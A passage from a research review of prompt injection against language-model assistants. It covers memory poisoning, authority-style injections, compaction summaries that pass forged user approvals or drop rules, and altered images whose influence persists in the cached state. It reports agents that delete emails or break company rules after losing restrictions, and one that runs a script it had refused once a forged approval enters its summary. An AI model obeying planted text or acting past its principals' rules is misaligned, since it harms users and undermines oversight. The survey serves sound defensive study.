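A fixed margin fails completely as the context grows, but a modest increase restores maximum performance. For large $N$, the required margin grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

Accuracy may be far below the ceiling, because the bound leaves out the combined weight of ordinary distractors. If $\tau$ equals $\sigma$, 100 distractors contribute an average of about 1.65 each to the softmax denominator, or 165 in total, while evidence with a margin of 3 contributes about 20. The evidence then typically receives about 11% of the attention, even if no single distractor scores close to it. The highest-scoring distractor dominates only when the temperature is low compared with the spread of the scores.

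Ghaffari and colleagues checked the theorem's assumptions on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B by measuring the attention each sentence received. The values did not follow a normal distribution, and with 100 sentences they were not independent in either model. The average highest value was still within 7% of $\sqrt{2\log N}$ for Llama. For Gemma, it was close to that value with 20 and 100 sentences, but about 50% above it with 50 sentences. They present the theorem as a diagnostic baseline and don't claim that it predicts a particular model's accuracy.

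### Three tests of retrieval

The first test used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a fact in passages from a novel, along with several decoys that gave different values in similar wording. GPT-4o answered correctly in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight out of ten at each of the longer lengths (300, 500 and 1,000 sentences). Every wrong answer was one of the decoys.

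This is weak support for the theorem. The drop was two trials out of ten, and accuracy didn't fall further as the passage more than tripled in length. A plateau is consistent with the theorem only if the base accuracy is close to 80%.

The second test kept the length at about 20,000 tokens and 300 records and varied the kind of distractor. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B all answered perfectly when the other records concerned unrelated objects. They did worst when every record used the same sentence template for a different character:

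| Other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same fictional world, different kind of fact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same template, different character | 89% | 97% | about 85% |
| Same template, same surname | 100% | 98% | about 89% |

Only Claude's 11-point drop was statistically significant, and that result excludes the roughly one-third of its calls that failed. Gemma's figures are even less reliable because 96% of its calls failed. The safest conclusion is that the content of the competing text can matter even when its length does not change.

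The third test used an evidence filter, a step that selects a few passages before the model answers. Each of the 100 questions required two supporting paragraphs. The researchers surrounded these with other paragraphs until the context reached one of seven lengths between 4,000 and 512,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 answered once from the full context and once from the 16 paragraphs that a standard keyword-search method ranked highest.

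| Context length | Correct, full context | Correct, 16 paragraphs | Filter kept both supporting paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 66% | 64% | 94% |
| 32,000 tokens | 65% | 65% | 92% |
| 128,000 tokens | 59% | 64% | 86% |
| 512,000 tokens | 57% | 59% | 79% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy with the full context held steady up to 32,000 tokens and then declined. At 512,000 tokens, on the questions where the filter kept both supporting paragraphs, the model answered 71% correctly with the filter and 60% without it, so removing competing text seemed to help. But the filter dropped at least one of the two paragraphs for 21% of the questions, which cancelled most of the gain.

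Keeping 192 paragraphs instead of 16 reduced that loss to 7% of questions and raised accuracy to 64%, seven points above the full context. The filtered prompt was only about 25,000 tokens long. With 100 questions, the confidence interval for the seven-point gain runs from 0 to 14 points, so the benefit is plausible but not established.

### When an attacker writes the competing text

The theorem assumes that distractors get their scores by chance, but an attacker can choose a distractor's wording. One passage that outscores the evidence is enough to reduce the ceiling to the base accuracy, even if it is the only other passage in the context.

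Another experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They asked Gemma-3-4B to find a secret code among 50 other sentences, and replaced some of these sentences with decoys that repeated the true sentence with a different number. Accuracy was 100% with no decoys, 67% with one, 33% with two and 7% with five. With unrelated filler and no decoys, it stayed at 100% even with 400 other sentences.

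The researchers attribute the drop to confusable text competing with the evidence, but guessing would produce much the same pattern. If a true sentence and its decoys differ only in the number, nothing in the prompt identifies the true one. Choosing at random would be correct 50% of the time with one decoy, 33% with two and 17% with five. With 15 trials per condition, the results are too imprecise to distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, one contradictory statement inserted by an attacker can do more damage than a large amount of irrelevant text.

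An evidence filter is also less reliable against text planted deliberately, because an attacker can write a passage that closely matches the expected question. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, tested this on their own filter, which keeps passages that are relevant to the question and similar to one another. Ordinary injections against Llama-3.1-70B succeeded less than 1% of the time. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew how the filter worked and planted two passages on the document's topic. These succeeded in 5% of short contexts and 23% of long ones. Length may not be the only reason for the difference, since the filter kept five passages from the short contexts and 40 from the long ones.

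The theorem doesn't settle whether longer contexts help or hurt an attacker. A longer context can help when the injected span is a distractor, because each additional passage competes with the honest evidence for the model's attention. It works against an attack that needs the model to attend to the injected span itself, because the honest text then competes with that span, as in the earlier example of a 50-token span. The theorem also concerns finding facts, and a model may attend to an injected instruction without following it.

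### Injection success in short and long contexts

Phan and colleagues also compared short and long contexts directly. They took 694 questions with short passages containing the answers and used GPT-5.4-mini to expand the surrounding text on the same topic. Contexts in this kind of dataset typically run to 100 to 300 words, and the expanded ones averaged 4,032. The researchers then tried five types of injection on each version, with no defence in place.

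| Model | Attack success, short | Attack success, long |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | 76% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76% | 73% |

Using more than ten times as much text had little effect on the attacks, and the direction of the effect varied by model. The test covers only open models and contexts of a few thousand words, so it provides little evidence about contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

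Length had a much larger effect on some defences. With a reminder before the retrieved text telling the model not to follow instructions in it, 43% of attacks succeeded in short contexts and 81% in long ones. Phan and colleagues think the surrounding text diluted the reminder. When the user's question was repeated after the retrieved text instead, attacks succeeded slightly less often in the longer contexts on all three models. This may be because the repeated question stays next to the model's answer however long the retrieved text is, while a reminder at the start gets further away. But this defence weakened against the attacker who planted two on-topic passages, with attack success rising from 16% to 40%.

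*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in papers, résumés, code changes and email threads, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Success depended heavily on the wording of the attack. When GPT-4.1 summarised emails, five established types of injection succeeded at most 2% of the time, while a sixth, which claimed to come from someone in authority, succeeded 68% of the time. This sixth type still works on more recent models, with an average success rate of 61% on GPT-5.6 across the four kinds of document. Without any injection, GPT-5.6 produced the output the attacker wanted in 8% of cases.

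Liu and colleagues argue that short tests overstate the strength of defences. Against MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, at most 1% of attacks succeeded on three older benchmarks, but 78% succeeded on the long documents. With PromptLocate, which tries to find and remove injected text, the success rate rose from 0% to 45%.

Length isn't the only possible cause, because the tasks also differ and the attack may too. The paper describes using the same established attack throughout the comparison, but the long-document figures match the paper's averages for the stronger authority attack. The paired test by Phan and colleagues is better evidence that length itself can weaken a defence, though it covers different defences.

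Comparisons between formats can also make length seem more protective than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on injections from real web pages. Attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time when the models received plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, and 0.2% with the server's raw response. HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, but some exceeded a model's context window, so the model failed before producing a usable answer. The code can also reveal that the injected text was hidden from human readers, which may make a model less likely to follow it.

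### Position in the document

The same injection can be much more effective in one part of a document than in another. In Liu and colleagues' code-review task, it succeeded 53% of the time in the first line and 87% in the last. Across their tasks, injections generally worked better in the middle or at the end than at the beginning. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier, legitimate instructions are less likely to override an injection that comes late in the input.

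The best position for a fact may not be the best position for an instruction. Ghaffari and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B with 20 documents and 40 real questions. It answered 52.5% correctly when the relevant document came first and between 32.5% and 40% when it came later. Keeping that document first and varying the total from 10 to 30 made almost no difference. The comparison with the instruction results is only suggestive, because the models and tasks are so different.

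When the model is given a single document, it receives the whole text before it answers, so an attacker can safely put the injection at the end. This placement was risky in Rashidi's experiments because the agent often finished before it reached a late injection.

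## Injected text copied into summaries and saved memory

Deleting a conversation removes injected text from the context, but the model may already have copied its content into a compaction summary or persistent memory. Persistent memory carries short notes about the user, such as a food allergy or a preferred file format, into later sessions. The model later reads the copy as part of its own record, often with no sign that the content came from a third party's document.

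An attack that relies on saved text has three stages. The assistant has to write the attacker's content into its record, a later context has to retrieve it, and the model has to use it. The chance of overall success is the product of the three:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{written and retrieved})$$

If each of the three stages succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 51% of the time. If a defence reduces any one stage's success rate to 5%, the whole attack succeeds at most 5% of the time. A compaction summary is always retrieved, because the software automatically puts it into the next context.

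### Sleeper memory poisoning

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three stages for persistent memory. Their attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant, and can't see the memory or take part in later sessions. The document contains text designed to make the assistant save a false statement about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular server. The saved statement stays inactive until a request in a later session makes it relevant.

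The researchers optimised one reusable wording and combined it with documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. Of the 700 test cases, 500 were attempts to change what the assistant says and 200 were attempts to change how it uses tools. In one set-up, the model saved entries itself using a memory tool, as ChatGPT does. In the other, separate software monitored the conversation and decided what to save.

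To test the later stages, the researchers put false entries among harmless ones and opened a new session without the document. Half of the new requests were on a topic related to the false entry. The table gives results for entries meant to change the assistant's actions. Its retrieval and use figures are for related requests.

| Model | Written by the model | Written by separate software | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
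|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 59% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 65% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude was protected almost entirely because it rarely saved these entries. When the researchers put them in its memory, it acted on 60% of them. It was much less resistant to entries about opinions and preferences, saving 64% of them with its own memory tool, while GPT-5.5 saved 99.8%.

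When a request was unrelated to the false entry, the software that selected memories retrieved the entry at most 18% of the time. Assistants that don't select memories lack this protection. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT puts every stored memory into the context, so the model itself has to ignore irrelevant entries. When a false entry was in the context but unrelated to the request, the models used it in at most 17% of cases.

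Complete attacks on related requests succeeded 3% to 66% of the time for entries about actions and 41% to 74% of the time for entries about opinions and preferences. On unrelated requests, they never succeeded more than 5% of the time. Multiplying the rates in the table can overstate the risk. For GPT-5.4, the product is 79%, higher than any rate the researchers found for a complete attack of this kind. The product is exact only if each rate comes from the cases that passed the previous stage, but the researchers measured the later stages separately.

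The researchers also tried some of the attacks on public web interfaces. The false entry reached memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their own tests, so the figures show that these attacks also work on real products but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

Four defences changed the assistant's instructions or the way it received documents. The simplest was a warning not to form memories from outside content, and the second was an automatically refined version of that warning. The third put markers around outside content and added a strict reminder, and the fourth combined markers with the simple warning. The researchers then let the attacker adapt the wording to each defence. The table shows how often the model still saved a false entry about opinions or preferences. The figures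 without a defence are for the original attack.

| Model | No defence | Simple warning | Refined warning | Markers | Markers and simple warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 93% | 3% | 84% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 90% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 99% | 65% | 3% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96% | 97% | 25% | 67% | 56% |

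No defence worked on every model. On Kimi, the refined warning held the attack's success rate to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% when the attacker adapted. A developer who tested the warning only against the original attack would have greatly overestimated its protection.

### Gemini, and attempts outside the laboratory

Google's deployed Gemini assistant had the same weakness. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger hid instructions in a document and asked Gemini to summarise it. The instructions told Gemini to save false information about the user once the user replied with an ordinary word such as "yes". Gemini then recorded, among other things, that he was 102 years old. As in the calendar-invitation attacks, the delay works because Gemini treats the user's reply as permission to use the tool, in this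 case the memory tool. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. Gemini notifies users when it saves a memory, so an attentive user could find and delete the entry.

Rehberger's attack was a demonstration, but companies have also tried to plant entries in assistants' memory. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported that companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prepared prompt, part of which asked it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, but the count doesn't show how many assistants saved the entry or changed a later recommendation because of it. The companies were trying to promote themselves, and documented cases of theft or sabotage through poisoned memory are harder to find.

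### MINJA and the effect of existing memories

Some agents keep one memory for all their users. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack Against LLM Agents* (2025), Dong, Xu and colleagues showed that an ordinary user could poison this shared memory just by asking questions. Their attack, MINJA, gets the agent to save flawed reasoning, which the agent then retrieves as an example when another user asks something similar.

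MINJA's reported success rates are above 95% for getting a malicious record into memory and about 70% for changing the victim's answer. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued that these figures came from idealized conditions. They repeated the attack on agents that answer questions about health records and found it much less effective when the memory already held legitimate entries, because the malicious records competed with them for retrieval.

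The objection applies mainly to the second stage. It doesn't directly apply to *Hidden in Memory*, where the software retrieved false entries for over 90% of related requests on most models, even though those entries competed with harmless ones. An attacker who can predict the later question can word an entry to match it, which offsets much of the competition.

### Screening entries or ranking them by source

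A memory system can block suspicious entries before saving them, or give less weight to entries from untrusted sources when it retrieves them. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested both defences on Aegis, a memory system that his own company develops. He measured how many questions an assistant could still answer correctly from its memory, which also shows any accuracy lost to a defence when there is no attack.

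In this attack, a model wrote three short exchanges for each of 120 questions about a user's past conversations. Each exchange stated a wrong answer in ordinary language and contained no instructions. One gave the user's number of Spotify playlists as 15, when it was 20. The 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory but cut accuracy from 85% to 30%.

Screening blocked none of them. In a separate test, the same screening in its strongest configuration caught 83% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences chosen to look suspicious. It checks for instructions, secrets and other suspicious features. A false number of playlists has none of these, so the filter could not detect the error without the correct number. In ordinary conversation, screening refused only 109 of 124,462 entries.

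Ranking by source had more effect, but at a higher cost. Aegis gives each entry a score that includes

$$w_s \times \text{similarity} + w_t \times \text{trust}$$

where similarity measures how closely the entry matches the question. Trust is 0 for an untrusted source, such as a web page, and 0.7 for the user's own conversation. If the other parts of the score are equal, an untrusted entry ranks above a trusted one only when its lead in similarity is greater than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$.

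With the weights that Aegis shipped with ($w_t = 0.15$, $w_s = 0.60$), the required lead was 0.175. The false entries reused the wording of the question, which gave them a lead of 0.32, so the defence made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the required lead to 0.544, and tested the result on three versions of the memory:

| Contents of the memory | Accuracy without ranking by source | Accuracy with the higher trust weight |
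|---|---|---|
| False entries from untrusted sources | 30% | 47.5% |
| The same, with many harmless entries also marked untrusted | 32% | 70% |
| No false entries, but the correct answers marked untrusted | 86% | 4% |

The 70% is a favourable case because none of the harmless untrusted entries held an answer. Ranking untrusted entries lower therefore removed irrelevant text along with the poisoned text. In the last version, the system retrieved no correct evidence for any of the 120 questions. An assistant that learns useful information from emails and web pages would lose that information in the same way.

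Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of the trust weight works well in this system, and suggests a quota on how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources. He hasn't built or tested one. A quota would reserve some room for legitimate outside information, but also for an attacker's entry. It would depend on accurate source labels, which compaction can destroy.

### Summaries that turn a document's text into the user's words

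Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can work for hours, so they often fill their context windows. Most widely used agents then compact the context into a summary, as *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes. Other systems compact the cached keys and values instead of the text, which preserves the influence of injected text in a different form.

Before compaction, the software knows which text came from the user and which came from a tool. Dabirsiaghi (2026) found in *Compaction Laundering* that five of nine coding agents discard this information before the summariser runs. They join the conversation into one string and mark each message with a plain-text label. A web page can contain a line that imitates the user's label, and the summariser cannot reliably tell it from a real message.

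He planted a forged message in which the user seemed to authorise running a script, then tested each agent's compaction prompt with three frontier models. In the five agents that join the messages into one text, 87% to 100% of summaries recorded the approval as the user's instruction. No summaries did so in the four agents that pass each message with its role attached. The forged label explains most of the difference. In a related test on pi, one of the five vulnerable agents, the same words succeeded 87% of the time with the label and 6% without it. Compacting five times in a row didn't strengthen or remove the false claim.

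A false approval in the summary didn't always lead the agent to act. In staged tests, an agent given pi's summary ran the attacker's script in all five runs when the original context was 26,000 tokens or shorter, and in two of five at 112,000 and at 263,000. The approval was less prominent in summaries of longer sessions. A genuine approval from the user produced the same rates at 26,000 and 263,000 tokens, so the drop doesn't mean the agent detected the forgery.

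Dabirsiaghi, who works at Pixee, also ran the full attack in pi itself. In three of six sessions, the agent refused to run the script, compacted its context and then ran it. The agent never did this in five comparison sessions without the forged line. He excluded a sixth comparison session because the agent ran the script before compaction. The sessions were short and he triggered compaction by hand, so the 50% rate is a rough figure for one agent and one model.

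The agent's written explanation of its refusal affected the outcome more than the forgery did. In constructed transcripts where the agent had explained in detail why the script was unsafe, the summary usually included those doubts, and the agent ran the script in only one of 40 attacked runs. Escaping the labels, so that the software treats an imitation as ordinary text, would block this particular attack route.

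Keeping the roles attached solves only part of the problem, because the summary itself must also be given a role in the new context. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and each time the software inserted the summary as a user message. This undermines any safeguard that treats user messages as the user's own words.

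One such safeguard is Progent, which reads the user's request and derives a list of permitted actions before the agent uses any tools. Fei and colleagues had it derive a new list for each request, because a list fixed at the start let the agent complete only 12% of later tasks instead of 68%. They tested it on simulated banking tasks containing an injected account number. The new list included the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary was in the position of the user's message, and in none of 28 when an identical summary was labelled as a tool result.

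Better summarisers help against injected instructions but much less against false data. Frontier models usually flagged an injected command as suspicious. In another test, a notice simply stated a different account number for the rent, although the user had already given the right one. Permissions derived from the summary then allowed payment to the wrong account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed payment to the wrong account.

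Fei and colleagues prove that a safeguard with nothing but text to go on can't avoid this. Let $p_L$ be the probability that it allows a payment when a legitimate source wrote the account number, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker did. Then

$$p_L - p_A \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the legitimate and forged texts, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a distance of 0.1, a safeguard that accepts 95% of legitimate account numbers must accept at least 85% of forged ones. Screening in Aegis failed for the same reason, since its false entries looked just like true ones.

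In their remedy, the software authenticates each user message on arrival and passes the exact words to the safeguard, Progent, while the agent works from the summary. In 40 attacked runs, the agent completed none of the attacker's actions. This protects an account number that the user has typed. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice using the details in it, the software still has to authenticate the invoice.

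### Summaries that drop the user's or developer's rules

A summary can also cause harm by leaving something out. An agent can reread its files after compaction, but a rule that existed only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it. This can happen without an attacker, and a filter for injected text would not detect the omission.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user approved. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the restriction. Repeating the restriction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. In a larger evaluation, summaries kept only 17% of such restrictions on average. A separate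 step that extracted the restrictions and attached them to the summary preserved over 90%.

Summaries can also drop rules set by an organisation, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. The models never broke a rule while its full text was in the context, but they did in 30% of runs after the context was compacted into a summary. The violation rate was 38% when the summary dropped the rule and 0% when it kept it. The rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Chen forced the summaries to be very short, so the 30% is probably high for products that allow longer ones. Rules in the system message weren't lost, because the software didn't compact that message.

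An attacker can try to cause such an omission by planting text that tells the summariser to leave out the rules. On average this did not increase violations, which occurred in 28% of runs compared with 30% for ordinary compaction. It did affect some otherwise safe models, such as GLM-5.1, whose violation rate rose from 0% to 22%. When Chen tried several wordings and kept the most effective for each model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a violation rate of 65% on the five tasks involving company rules. The long document in that test had already produced a rate of 40% without any instruction to the summariser, so the wording accounts for only part of the result.

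Keeping the rules outside the summary and reinserting them after each compaction brought violations back to 0% and used about 47 tokens. This defense failed in 17% of runs when planted text was presented as a newer operator policy, and in 10% when the software also labelled the original rules as impossible to override. Marking outside content as untrusted, which helped some models resist false memories, made no difference here because it can't restore a rule that is already missing from the summary.

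## An image that still steers the model after it is removed

A text summary can carry an attack forward only through its words. Some systems also keep cached keys and values when they shorten a context, and these can still reflect an input that the software has removed. Dobre and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this with a slightly altered photograph. In their experiments, the model still gave the attacker's stock tip when later asked about shares, even though the software had hidden the photograph from it.

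### The original attack

These experiments build on the attack that Schlarmann and Hein (2026) introduced in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*. An attacker slightly alters an appealing photograph, such as one of a landmark, and posts it online. A user gives the photograph to a chatbot and asks where the place is. The model answers correctly and behaves normally until the user asks a trigger question, such as which stock to buy. It then recommends what the attacker chose.

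Schlarmann and Hein tried four recommendations: GameStop shares, a political party, a Motorola phone, and an Apple car that doesn't exist. They changed each colour value in the image by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is hard to notice.

The photograph stays in the context for the whole conversation, so the model can attend to it directly when the trigger question arrives. But an image optimised only to produce the target reply almost never worked beyond the first turn. Schlarmann and Hein therefore also optimised the image to keep the model's first answer correct, and varied the length of the conversations they optimised it on. Those conversations had at most eight turns, but the attack still worked in tests with up to 27 turns and more than 10,000 tokens between the image and the trigger question.

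Success rates varied widely across the three open models tested, though some images worked for every model and target. An attacker can test many images in advance and publish only the ones that work. Images made for one model also worked on two fine-tuned versions of it, but making the images requires white-box access to the base model.

Dobre and colleagues then tested what happens when the model can no longer attend to the image at the trigger question. The original attack never produced the attacker's target (a 0% success rate), and the model coherently declined to make a recommendation.

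### Information that remains by default

Despite this failure, hiding an input may still leave traces of it. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and summarise each one. The software then hides each block but keeps the summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block.

To find out what those keys and values contained, the researchers put a random five-digit code into one block and trained a small classifier to read the digits from the cache. The classifier identified 60% to 70% of the digits from the cached state of the block's summary, even though the summary's text had nothing to do with the code. It still identified 27% from the next summary's cached state in an 8-billion-parameter model and 23% in a 32-billion-parameter one, although the model could not attend to the block while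 processing that summary. Guessing would give 10%, which is what the classifier scored on a summary that came before the code.

A model won't necessarily use a detail that a classifier can read. In *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use such a detail. They assigned it a fruit, had it write a sequence of numbers, removed the turn containing the assignment, and asked which fruit it had been given. The trained model always picked the right fruit from a list of five when the number sequence was long enough, but its recall was unreliable when the sequence was only 16 or 32 tokens long.

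An attacker who can't retrain the victim's model has to optimise the image so that what it leaves in the cache changes the reply.

### Optimising an image to work after removal

In the attack by Dobre and colleagues, the conversation starts with the image and a question about it. A varying number of unrelated turns follow, then the software removes the image and the user asks the trigger question. The attacker controls only the image and doesn't know what the user will discuss, so the optimisation has to cover many different conversations.

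It has two objectives: the model should answer the opening question correctly while the image is visible, and answer the trigger question with the attacker's target after the image is hidden. The original attack scored the target reply with the image still visible, so its optimisation did not reward influence that persisted after the image was hidden.

Once the image is removed, the model can no longer attend to it when generating the reply. For a given conversation text, the image can then affect the reply only through the keys and values of tokens that the model processed while the image was visible. The optimisation can therefore improve the second objective only by changing those keys and values.

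Dobre and colleagues first tried the idea without images. They took three short passages, such as a notice about a library's seed exchange, and adjusted the numbers that represent their words inside Qwen3-8B. The altered passages still produced the target after the software hid them, so persistence doesn't depend on images. But an attacker couldn't use this method on a web page, because the adjusted numbers don't correspond to any real text. An ordinary image file, by contrast, can carry small numerical changes to the model.

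### Four ways to remove the image

The researchers tested four removal settings, which differ in when the model loses access to the image and how much of the conversation it can still use:

| Removal setting | The model can attend to the image until | Available at the trigger question |
|---|---|---|
| At the trigger question | the trigger question | the whole text of the conversation |
| After the first turn | the end of its first answer | the whole text of the conversation |
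| Compaction, image visible to the summariser | the end of the summary | system prompt, summary and later turns |
| Compaction, image hidden after the first turn | the end of its first answer | system prompt, summary and later turns |

In every setting, the text that remains available keeps its original keys and values. The software hides the image by blocking attention to it. Deleting the image's entries from the cache would have the same effect, as long as the remaining tokens keep their positions.

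The last setting is the strictest because the image can directly influence only the model's first answer, which is no longer available at the trigger question. To affect the reply, that influence has to pass from the first answer into the summary, and from there to the reply.

### Success with the conversation intact

The main tests used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the target recommendation after the trigger question and hadn't mentioned it earlier. With the conversation text intact, the basic attack succeeded in roughly 80% to 90% of cases for the stock and the political party, and in 40% to 60% for the car and the phone. These ranges include tests that removed the image at the trigger question and tests that removed it after the first turn.

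The researchers used landmark photographs for the stock and party, and everyday photographs for the car and phone. The gap could therefore come from the images, the targets or both.

Some of these attacks made the model's ordinary replies worse, which might alert the user. A second version also trained the image to keep those replies close to the normal model's. When the image was removed at the trigger question, this version succeeded almost as often as the first, and the quality score for the phone conversations rose from 0.46 to 0.92 out of 1. Staying unnoticed was much harder for the attacker when the image was removed after the first turn, because the model could attend to it only once. The success rate fell from 62% to 32% for the car and from 50% to 18% for the phone, and quality did not consistently improve.

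The attack's success rate also fell as conversations grew longer, to about 20% for the phone in the longest ones. In some of these failures, the model recommended a different party from the one the attacker chose, so the image may influence replies for longer than the success rate suggests.

### Conversations of up to 100 turns

The first images were trained on conversations with at most six unrelated turns. Dobre and colleagues trained new ones for the stock recommendation on conversations with up to 12 or 20 unrelated turns, then tested them in conversations of up to 100 turns, the longest of which had about 40,000 tokens. They trained three versions of each of 20 photographs and used only the best-performing version of each for the headline result.

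| Most unrelated turns in training | Success after 100 turns, best of three | Success after 100 turns, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 23% |
| 12 | 85% | 42% |

Training the images on conversations of up to 20 turns brought no further gain. Images trained on longer conversations also received more optimisation steps in total, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference.

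The two columns answer different questions. The average is the better estimate for a single altered image, and the best of three describes an attacker who can make several and discard the failures. If three versions each had an independent 42% chance, at least one would succeed with probability

$$1-(1-0.42)^3 \approx 80\%$$

This is close to the reported 85%, so repeated attempts can account for nearly all the gap. But the researchers chose the best version using the same conversations they used to measure its success. A real attacker would have to choose before knowing the victim's conversation and would probably do somewhat worse.

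### Replication on Gemma

Dobre and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-4-12B, another open model, and removed the image at the trigger question. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of conversations with up to three unrelated turns and in 73% of those with six. The unaltered photograph never produced the target.

The Gemma result is more informative than a simple repetition because in 40 of the model's 48 layers, each token can attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. In a longer conversation, the trigger question couldn't attend directly to the image in those layers even if the image were still in the context. The image's influence must have passed through the other eight layers, which attend to the whole context, or from one stretch of conversation to the next.

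The replication used only one version of each image per target and two conversations per version. The researchers also changed the training method, so we can't tell from the figures whether Gemma is more or less resistant than Qwen.

### Compaction that keeps the summary's cache

In the compaction tests, the model wrote a summary after one to four unrelated turns. The software then hid all the earlier turns, including the image and the opening question and answer. Only the system prompt and the summary remained, with the keys and values that the model had computed for them before the removal. Up to four more turns followed before the trigger question.

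A text summary can pass on an attack by repeating it, as when a coding agent's summary records a forged approval. Dobre and colleagues ruled this out by counting an attack as a failure if the target's name appeared in the summary or any earlier reply.

| | Image visible to the summariser | Image hidden after the first turn |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 89% | 70% |
| Trigger question directly after compaction | 96% | 76% |
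| Trigger question four turns later | 78% | 56% |
| Success with every quality check passed | 64.4% | 56.8% |

The last row uses the strictest measure, which requires a coherent recommendation, a fully coherent summary, and no earlier reply with a quality score of zero. These requirements lower the success rate more when the summariser can attend to the image, partly because the image sometimes disrupts the summary. In one conversation, the summary repeated a phrase about the photograph until it reached the length limit, and the model still recommended GameStop afterwards.

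The stricter figures could be slightly too low, because a manual check found that the automated judge was too harsh on some short, repetitive summaries. The researchers also didn't run matching conversations with unaltered images, so they can't tell how many of the bad summaries the attack caused.

All four rows use the best of three versions of each image, chosen separately for each conversation length. Choosing one version for all lengths gives average success rates of 85% and 68%, which are still best-case figures.

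### Swapping the cache

An altered image could also change the words of the model's replies in ways that no keyword check would detect, and those words might then lead to the target. To separate the effect of the words from that of the cache, Dobre and colleagues generated a conversation with the altered image, then processed the same text again with the original photograph. The two caches had identical tokens and differed only because of the changes to the pixels.

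They divided each cache into the first turn and the later turns and combined the parts in different ways. They then hid the image, asked the trigger question and recorded how often the model gave the target recommendation. They repeated this with a conversation generated from the original photograph. The percentages cover only cases in which the full attack worked, so the full attack's rate is 100% by definition.

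| Text generated with | First-turn cache from | Later-turn cache from | Image trained for removal at the trigger question | Image trained for removal after the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| altered image | altered | altered | 100% | 100% |
| altered image | altered | original | 7% | 76% |
| altered image | original | altered | 20% | 0% |
| altered image | original | original | 0% | 0% |
| original image | altered | altered | 57% | 92% |
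| original image | altered | original | 0% | 32% |
| original image | original | altered | 10% | 0% |
| original image | original | original | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row gives the strongest evidence that the cache causes the effect. The conversation contains every word the model wrote under attack, but the model never produces the target when the cache is computed from the original photograph. In the fifth row, the words come from a normal conversation, and the model still produces the target in 57% or 92% of cases when it uses the altered cache. The words also contribute something, since both rates are below 100%.

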